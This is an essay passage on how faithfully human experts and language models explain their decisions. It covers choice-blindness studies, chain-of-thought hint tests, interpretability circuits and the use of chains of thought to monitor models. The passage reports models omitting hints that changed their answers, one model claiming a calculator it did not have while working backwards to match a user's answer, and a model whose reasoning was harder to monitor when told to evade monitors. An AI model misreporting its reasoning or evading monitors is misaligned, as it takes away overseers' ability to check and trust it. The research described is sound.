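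In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and those who had learnt that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports did not closely match the pairs' real influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

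Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them later said that this had helped. Some had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

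According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their choices by considering what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, much as a spectator would, rather than by observing the cause in their own minds. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it is neither. For example, nobody thinks of shelf position when explaining why they like a pair of stockings, because it seems an unlikely reason.

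The experiments do not show how often people's explanations are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. The stocking experiment also shows a pattern only across the group, and cannot identify which shoppers chose the right-most pair because of its position.

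### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual's explanation of a choice is wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even when counting those who said later that they had noticed something. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this method, which they call choice blindness, as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

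Some of the reasons people gave could not have been the real ones, because they mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might explain the choice by saying they liked dark hair. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. But a few people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked. For example, they praised a woman's smile when the photograph they now held showed someone solemn. These people had evidently retained something from the original choice.

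Other laboratories have found the same effect, but detection rates vary widely. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version in Singapore in which people immediately noticed 16.9% of the switches. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports overall detection rates of 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people detected 61% of the changes when they had to identify someone, a task closer to that of an eyewitness, though more than half of these detections came only in retrospect.

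*Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues, partly from measurements of people's pupils, that many participants detect the swap. Some may notice it and say nothing, perhaps because it seems rude to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. If so, the experiments overstate how badly people know their own choices. They still give reason for caution when judging someone else's explanation, because a person who plays along can sound as sincere as one who is fooled.

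None of these experiments tested professionals on work they had trained for. A surgeon's decision to operate is also very different from a mild preference between two strangers' faces, and she presumably has a firmer memory of which operation she recommended. The experiments make it likely that experts sometimes misreport the causes of their judgements, but they do not measure how often.

### Where people explain themselves well

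The best recent evidence for the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given to each. The researchers calculated the weights that best fitted the choices and measured how closely the reported weights correlated with them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no relation.

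The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction was only 0.44. People were less good at reporting their whole method, such as whether they had ignored everything but the most important feature. Between a third and a half got it entirely right, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

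These results also count against Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people only guess at their own reasons, as an observer would. Morris and colleagues showed other people a participant's choices and paid them for accurately working out how she had made them. These observers did clearly worse than she had. If the theory were right, she should have had no advantage over them.

However, the task made accurate reporting easier. The researchers set out all nine features in advance and told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. About half the participants in the homes studies used only one feature, which is easy to report, although the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 excluding these participants. The task also had no hidden influence of the kind that Nisbett and Wilson studied. The two sets of experiments are fairly consistent if people can report the considerations they knowingly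 weigh but often miss influences they don't suspect. A doctor may accurately report that she relied on the chest pain and the blood test, without realising that she would have read the ECG differently if a colleague had not already said "heart attack".

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual reading of the stocking experiment on philosophical grounds. It argues that the position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' decision-making and not part of the process itself, so their ignorance of it does not show that introspection about deciding is untrustworthy. That may well be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants a faithful explanation, because the position still influenced the choice and the shoppers left it out of their explanations.

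The experiments cast much more doubt on experts' accounts of their own thinking than on what they say about their patients. An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good reason, as with the bank's letter about missed payments. A nurse who says she called the doctor because a baby's temperature had dropped may really have been alarmed by the baby's colour, but the doctor can still check the temperature on the chart.

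### When intuition deserves confidence

When experts cannot explain an intuition, other people need another way to decide whether to trust it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others who made good decisions quickly. They explored their disagreement together and found that they largely agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert has to have learnt those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a good guide, because someone whose intuition has no basis can feel just as sure.

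Anaesthesia meets both conditions. If an anaesthetist gives too much of a drug that lowers blood pressure, the monitor shows the drop within minutes, and the next patient's body will respond in roughly the same way. After several thousand operations, her sense that something is wrong has been tested thousands of times.

Picking individual shares for the long term offers neither reliable signs nor quick, clear feedback. If a sign reliably predicted that a share would rise, other traders would buy on it until the price had already gone up. Results take years to arrive and depend heavily on luck, so a fund manager can spend her whole career wrong about why she did well. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same group. People who spend thirty years in such a field learn a great deal about it without learning to predict it.

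Many jobs fall between these cases. A radiologist works with regular material, since tumours of one kind tend to look alike, but she may never hear whether a shadow she dismissed was cancer. Her hospital could improve her intuition by sending her the later results. A professional can also have good intuitions about some tasks and poor ones about others. A psychiatrist sees at once how a patient reacts to a question but may never learn whether the patient was well five years later.

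### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have also compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of using information about a person. A clinician can weigh it in her head, or a formula can combine it the same way every time, for example by adding points for previous convictions to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in all but one the formula did at least about as well as the clinicians.

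William Grove and colleagues, in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), compared experts' predictions with those of formulas across 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. In many of the remaining studies, the two were about equally accurate.

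A formula that imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert, partly because people are inconsistent. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg studied clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a formula to imitate each psychologist. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. They gave the test scores roughly the same weights as the psychologists did, but fatigue didn't affect them and they always gave patients with identical scores the same diagnosis.

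Experts retain some advantages over formulas. They usually decide what information a formula should use, and they can take account of facts that its makers never considered. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. This only helps if the observer can tell a decisive fact from a hunch, and an expert who overrules the formula whenever she feels inclined to will lose most of its benefit.

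These studies bear on whether people *rightly* trust experts without a mechanistic understanding of how they think. In some of the fields that Meehl and Grove examined, people trusted unaided judgement although a simple formula would have done as well or better. If so, people have little reason to trust a language model just because its workings are no harder to understand than a psychiatrist's. The studies don't favour opaque software either, since many of the successful formulas were short enough for anyone to read, like the bank's rule about income and missed payments.

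### Learning from what experts do

Goldberg derived his formulas from the psychologists' decisions without asking for their reasons. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a language model, hoping to turn tacit knowledge into written advice.

Cho and colleagues used real conversations between mathematics tutors and young children, each ending with a mistake by the child. Expert teachers had written the replies they would have given. Another team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations with novice and expert replies and asked it to write a second guide, setting out the experts' thinking as a series of steps. They then tested both guides on conversations outside the 320.

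When GPT-4o wrote the replies, they scored 0.246 points higher on a ten-point scale with its own guide than with the guide from the interviews. In a second experiment, people who had never tutored mathematics read one of the guides and wrote replies themselves. Their scores were 0.517 points closer to the experts' with GPT-4o's guide than with the interview guide.

The title overstates the result. Most of the improvement was in how caring the replies sounded, and neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in usefulness between the two guides. GPT-4o's guide had tutors begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which a person could think of without reading 320 conversations. The human guide included encouragement only as one of many options. General tips from a college tutoring centre scored about as well overall as GPT-4o's guide but worse on usefulness, which is some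 evidence that the model had picked up something specific to teaching mathematics.

The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4o also did the marking. The results were similar when a model from another company marked the replies, and eight experienced tutors' scores agreed moderately well with GPT-4o's on usefulness and better on tone. But GPT-4o's replies also beat the experts' own by 0.675 points. Perhaps it tutors better than they do, or perhaps the marking rewards warmth that good teachers use sparingly. No child received any of the replies, so nobody knows which would have taught more. An older, weaker model also failed at the task, and its guide produced worse replies than the human one.

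The guide could be useful even if it doesn't faithfully explain how the expert teachers worked. Nobody tested whether they had followed the steps in GPT-4o's list, and a sensible procedure for producing good replies need not be the one they used. Cho and colleagues do show that others can learn something about an expert's skill from her work even if she can't describe it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter had already shown this by patiently interviewing nurses.

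### What experts can do when challenged

Suppose an intensive-care doctor decides not to admit an elderly man, and his daughter objects. The doctor can't describe what happened in her own brain, and she may be wrong about what led to her decision. She can still cite the unit's admission criteria, explain which findings worry her, say what change in his condition would make her admit him, and acknowledge that she is unsure. If the daughter says that her father was walking five miles a day until last week, the doctor can reconsider with that in mind.

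All of this is useful because other people can check most of it. They can find out whether the daughter's information is true, and another doctor can examine the patient. Even a claim about the doctor's own motives can be tested to some extent. If she says that age played no part, the hospital can check her past decisions to see whether she refused older patients more often than younger ones who were equally ill.

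Doctors regularly rely on one another for such checks. Abgrall and colleagues compare understanding an AI model's result to asking a colleague for a second opinion, and some of the senior clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed sign off ECGs for their departments. One junior doctor described being terrified when the software in an ECG monitor printed "STEMI", a serious kind of heart attack, above a trace in which she could not see one. A colleague who had said the same thing could have shown her which part of the trace worried him, and she could have told him that she disagreed.

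Colleagues are far from a perfect safeguard. They often trained in the same places and learnt the same mistakes, and a junior doctor may not want to contradict the person who writes her references. Asking for reasons also has limits, since people in the choice-blindness experiments gave plausible reasons for choices they had never made. A second opinion is most useful when the second doctor examines the patient or reads the trace before hearing the first doctor's opinion.

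## How far a language model's reasoning can be explained

A doctor can ask a language model for its reasons, as she would a colleague, and the reply will usually be clear and well organised. That clarity is no better a guide to the model's actual reasoning than it is to a person's, but researchers can test a model's explanation in ways that are impossible with a person. They can ask the same model the same question again with one detail changed, or alter its calculations midway, and see how the answer changes.

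### Reasoning in writing

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Suppose a patient weighs 62 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram each day, in three equal doses. The model might write that 62 × 15 = 930 and 930 ÷ 3 = 310, then answer 310 milligrams per dose. The steps help because a model continues from all the text so far, including its own, so once it has written "930" it only has to divide by three.

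A chain of thought is often part of the process that produces the answer, unlike a surgeon's explanation after an operation, which has no effect on what she did. But the network calculates every token of the chain, and those calculations do not appear in the text. The chain may therefore not be faithful, because a factor can influence the answer without being mentioned in it.

### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's chain of thought can omit something that changed its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

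In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a larger version of the test. Suppose a model answers B to a biology question. The experimenter asks again, adding that a professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the hint has probably changed its answer. The chain of thought counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the professor's opinion. According to Young, when hints changed the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, its chains of thought mentioned them only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

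Young tested the same six categories of hint on 12 models whose developers had published the weights. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. A third put a fake answer key in the question's formatting, a fourth described what an automatic grader expected, and a fifth claimed the answer came from unauthorised access to a database. The sixth moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. This rarely had any effect, and Young left it out of the main analysis.

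The other five hints led the models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times. A separate language model judged the chains of thought in these cases and found that 69.7% acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models. All 12 models predate the leading systems of autumn 2026.

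The exact percentages deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost double what Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging more lenient. Young also tried a second method, which first searched for words such as "professor". It counted 97.3% of the relevant chains as acknowledging the professor's opinion, while the judge counted 53.9%. The gap is probably due to chains that mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for the answer.

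A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read. Young suggests that the models suppress this information in what they show users. However, the models were instructed to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for reasons.

The test may also wrongly fail some chains of thought for not mentioning the hint. A model that was unsure between two options could have switched merely because the question had extra words in it, and landed on the hinted answer by chance. It would then have had no use of the hint to acknowledge in its reasoning.

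Even so, this is better evidence about individual explanations than Nisbett and Wilson could get from shoppers. An experimenter can make a model repeat a choice with the options rearranged and no memory of the first time, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with a shopper choosing stockings.

### Incomplete accounts and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. A network carries out many calculations at once, but a chain of thought is a single sequence of text, so any readable account of those calculations has to omit a great deal. They think hint tests often misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful.

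The researchers first repeated the usual result on three fairly small models, where the hint test labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. They then replaced each unfaithful chain with three dots and asked the model for its answer again. If the answer changed, the deleted reasoning must have contributed to the original answer, even though it never mentioned the hint. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many comparisons, and 60% of the time for one model with one kind of hint.

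Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question 128 times. They reasoned that if a chain of thought leaves out the hint only because it is short and selective, some of the other attempts should include it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a small Google model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of 16 explanations. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%, and when the hint was a fake answer key, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

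That 90% is less reassuring than it sounds because it is for 16 explanations, and a patient normally gets one. If every explanation had the same independent chance *p* of mentioning the professor, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^16 = 0.9, which makes *p*, the patient's chance of learning about the professor, about 13%.

The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is still useful. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of both missed payments and the applicant's postcode, but its chain of thought mentions only the payments. That explanation is true, but it omits the one factor the applicant might want to challenge in court. How much an omission matters depends on what the model left out, and a hint test is useful because the experimenter has chosen a factor that the explanation should mention.

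A hint can also influence an answer more or less visibly. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes a slight bias that builds up over many sentences from reasoning so illogical that a model without the hint would immediately identify the flaw. Experimenters can tell these apart by having the model continue many times from various points in a chain of thought and seeing where the answers start to shift. If the bias builds up gradually, a doctor could check each sentence and find nothing wrong.

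### Monitoring a model through its reasoning

AI companies also read chains of thought to catch agents that break rules. The text does not have to be complete for this purpose, as long as it reveals violations often enough. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can be very informative to monitors even when they do not match the model's internal calculations.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Chen and colleagues found that models used hints more when training rewarded them for exploiting the hints, but according to Young, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. That makes sense if training rewards only the final answer, since describing how the model reached it earns no extra reward.

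In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly released model, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break security and safety restrictions overall. The company nevertheless concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their chains of thought.

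Fortune's *Reports OpenAI’s Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern over looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more of its work before it produces any text. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

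This would be a loss even though chains of thought are often unfaithful. A hospital that can read a model's written reasoning can at least find a wrong patient weight or a misplaced decimal point in a dose calculation.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Other researchers look for explanations in the network itself, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) distinguish this approach from attempts to explain particular outputs, and say both are at an early stage.

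Like single weights, a network's individual units, called neurons, tend to play a part in many unrelated subjects, so an engineer learns little from knowing that one is active. Researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. They design it so that only a few of its units are active at a time, and many of these units, called features, correspond to one recognisable thing. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages that activate it and names it after the subject they share, such as Texas.

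A circuit is a set of features that influence one another on the way to an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace circuits and tried it on simple behaviour in an 18-layer model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. Their readable network had 30 million features. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so they had access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have.

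In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered Austin. It could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital, or remembered a sentence that contained both cities. The researchers found features for Texas between the features for Dallas and those for Austin, which suggested the two-step route. They tested this with an intervention, a change to the activity inside the network while it runs. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

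This comes close to mechanistic understanding as defined earlier, since the researchers correctly predicted what changing a step would do. They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route, so even for a question this simple, saying that the model worked out the state first is only part of the explanation.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Schools teach children to add numbers such as 36 and 59 one column at a time. Six and nine make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95.

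Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two calculations at the same time. One group of features estimates the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get roughly 92. Another group uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

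The researchers then asked the model to explain briefly how it had got the answer. Its reply described the school method, including the carried 1. The researchers checked the network's activity for this version of the question and found the same parallel routes as before.

The model's explanation is partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 give a final 5. But it leaves out the estimate and describes carrying, which has no counterpart in the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced. They think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and learns to explain addition separately. Training adjusted the weights until the sums came out right, without anyone choosing a method. The model learned to explain addition by imitating text by people, who mostly write about carrying.

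Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have explained their choices wrongly for a similar reason, but someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying usually knows that she carried, because she had to keep the 1 in mind. The model gave a false account of a kind of step that people can normally report.

The false account does no harm when someone only wants to check the answer, because the school method is correct and anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95. The account would mislead an engineer who wanted to predict the model's errors. She would expect forgotten carries, but the circuit suggests that she should also look for answers like 85 or 105, where the last digit is right and the estimate is too far out.

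### When the explanation matches

The same methods sometimes confirm what a model writes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked it which one other symptom to check for, and it chose disturbed vision. The reason it gave was that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

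The question had not mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for the condition were active inside the network. Pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure features. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct problems it had also represented. In this case, the model's rationale included a real cause of its answer.

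Lindsey and colleagues stress that it was a textbook case. They had less success explaining the model's reasoning about a man with fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, a sensible question because it helps to distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the researchers couldn't tell from the circuit whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or simply produced a symptom that goes with heart disease.

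A single model can also be faithful on one problem and unfaithful on the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced three chains of thought that all looked like ordinary working, but only the first was faithful. In that one, it calculated the square root of 0.64 using the square root of 64. The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly, and it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. In another version of that problem, the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

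### How much researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose the prompts themselves, many of them short and simple, and they report that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of the model's behaviour can be explained, and nobody has such an estimate. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, says that developers "don’t understand how models do most of the things they do".

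The readable network also only approximates the original's activity, and the researchers cannot interpret the difference. It does not replace attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words to use at each step. The researchers could therefore show that the model worked backwards from the user's 4, but not why attention picked out the 4. That missing explanation matters more than the one they found to a regulator worried about models that give users the answers they want to hear.

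Interventions make up for some of this because they act on the original model. If suppressing the pre-eclampsia features changes the recommendation as predicted, those features probably matter, even if the rest of the computation is only roughly understood. But the researchers acknowledge that they knew roughly what they were looking for in these examples. An auditor with no particular suspicion would have a much harder job, and would be working with newer models and tasks far longer than naming the capital of Texas.

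### Whether a model can observe itself

Part of the problem in the addition example is that the model seems to have been unable to observe its own method. However, some experiments have found signs that models have a limited ability of this kind.

Felix Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations. They also trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better, even though the second had plenty of evidence to learn from. This resembles the advantage that people choosing homes to rent had over observers. But the result held only on simple tasks, and predicting an answer is not the same as knowing how one arrives at it.

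Jack Lindsey tested self-observation more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's pattern of activity for a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he had injected the concept, he knew what a correct report would be. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable conditions.

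In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually replied that it had not. If Lindsey had also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The model therefore seemed to be checking the word against its earlier activity, not just inventing a plausible story. But the added concept could also mislead the model into accepting a word it had not written, a trick similar to the swapped photographs.

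An ability that works a fifth of the time in ideal conditions interests scientists, but a hospital could not rely on it. Nobody knows how closely reporting one injected concept resembles explaining a whole diagnosis, where many influences act together and no experimenter knows the right answer in advance.

### Tacit knowledge in a network

If models cannot explain much of what they do, they may have something like an expert's tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that they do, using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition. Under that definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes something inside the system that guides its behaviour, even though nobody could read the rule directly from the system.

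Davies sets three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, as words do. Inputs that are alike in meaning must lead to the output through the same cause inside the system. And the forms in which the system represents those inputs must share a feature that sends them to that cause.

Suppose a network completes three differently worded sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or all three answers might depend on one stored fact. The answers are the same either way, but researchers can tell which by altering what the network uses to complete one of the sentences. The other two answers would change as well only if all three depended on the same fact.

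Kevin Meng and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-J, an early language model. They located activity that seemed important for recalling a fact, then changed the weights there so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its answers to other wordings of the question mostly changed too, while its answers about most unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding takes this as good but preliminary evidence that the second condition holds.

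Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third condition because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. For example, "coffee" has slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models give similar patterns to words with similar meanings, and that this similarity is enough for the model to process them in the same way. This condition is weaker than Davies's, but it seems reasonable if the interventions show that the inputs share a cause.

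Budding notes that when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments on editing facts in a language model, they could change a fact about as well by editing parts of the network other than where it seemed to be stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found where the model stores the fact.

Even if Budding is right, Davies's kind of tacit knowledge differs from Polanyi's. A cyclist cannot state the rule she follows, but GPT-J can produce the sentence that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Only the way the network stores the fact is tacit. "Knowledge" is also too strong a word here, because after the edit GPT-J met Davies's conditions just as well when it placed the tower in Rome. An organised internal cause makes a model's answers consistent and gives engineers something to look for, but it does not make the answers true.

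### Explaining well and performing well

A model can also perform well at a subject while explaining it badly, or the reverse. This is separate from whether it describes its own workings faithfully. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on two technical tasks and compared how often their actions worked with how often their explanations matched the measurements.

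In one task, the models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. They had little information about what happened in the hardware, and their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other task, they adjusted the settings used to train a machine-learning system, where the measurements revealed more about what was going wrong. There, their explanations were right more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from the prose which kind of failure to expect.

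Two jobs are too few to support a general rule about when each kind of failure occurs. The estimated combined difference of 61 points is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval 33 to 91). But a few clear cases are enough to show that a fluent explanation does not guarantee competence. In a hospital, a model might diagnose an infection correctly and then choose a drug that won't treat it, and an examiner who marked only the written reasoning would pass that answer. The model might also recommend the right antibiotic for the wrong reason, which an examiner would miss by marking only the prescription.

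In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that analysts could at least vary the inputs to a narrow program, such as one that estimates whether someone will reoffend, and see which ones mattered. With general-purpose models, they say, fluent rationalisations supply "only the appearance of explanation". They are right about rationalisations that nobody checks. But the hint experiments also work by varying the input, and a police force could do the same, for example by changing only the suspect's name in a report and asking the model for a new risk assessment. This would be harder than with a narrow program because there are many more things to vary.

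### The model and the expert compared

People and models are opaque in different respects, and a regulator can do more about some of these than others.

| | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in self-report | Likely when the influence is one she doesn't suspect, but nobody knows the rate among professionals at work | Frequent in tests, at rates that vary with the model, the hint and the way of judging |
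| Access to internals | Very little | The developer can read and change every number but can interpret only a small part |
| Repeatability | She remembers the case, so nobody can rerun the decision from the start | Testers can ask the same question thousands of times, with or without one detail |
| Stability of reasons across cases | Imperfect, but colleagues can remind her of what she said last time | Can vary between runs and between kinds of influence, and may change with an update |
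| Kinds of mistake | Mostly familiar, such as haste, tiredness or a missed sign | Some familiar, others that no honest expert would make |

The error rates from the choice-blindness and hint experiments can't be compared directly to decide whether people or language models explain their reasoning more faithfully. One experiment tested whether people noticed a card trick, the other whether models mentioned a line of text, and in both the researchers set out to cause errors. No study has given doctors and models the same patients, planted the same misleading suggestion and compared their explanations. Until someone does, the evidence supports the claim that neither people nor models give reliably faithful explanations, but it doesn't show that they are equally unreliable.

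A language model has a clear advantage over a doctor in repeatability. A hospital checking a doctor's past decisions for bias against older patients will never find two patients who differ only in age. With a model, it can rerun the same case and change only the age. This test doesn't require access to the model's weights or its explanation of its reasoning.

Stability is a bigger problem. In Young's test, the chains of thought of Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, acknowledged the automatic grader hint in 96.4% of the cases where it had changed the answer, but the professor's opinion in only 24.2%. So a hospital that found that a model acknowledged one kind of influence could not assume it would acknowledge another. People's explanations are uneven too, as the students' explanations of their detergent choices were, but a doctor who gives conflicting reasons on different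 days can expect to be asked about it. A model that keeps no record of the earlier conversation cannot reconcile its answers, although the hospital can log them and look for conflicts.

Supervisors find unfamiliar mistakes the hardest to allow for. A senior doctor checks a chart because she knows a tired junior may misread it, but she has no similar reason to check that a junior who says he used a calculator actually had one.

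## Whether AI should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people

Since neither people nor language models reliably explain their own decisions, some philosophers think it inconsistent to demand more transparency from AI than from people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this parity argument but sets it out clearly:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
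2. If it is, then people who want opaque AI to be more transparent are mistaken.
3. So they are mistaken.

Premise 1 remains open, because nobody has compared the explanations of doctors and models on the same cases. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which assumes that whatever makes human opacity acceptable is also true of AI. A bank accepts that its loan officers can't describe what happens in their brains, but it knows a good deal about loan officers and may not know as much about its software.

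Another defence of opaque AI doesn't mention human minds at all. Doctors have long used treatments that nobody understood, and patients have benefited.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium works. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022), which disagrees with London, lists further examples from other writers, including penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

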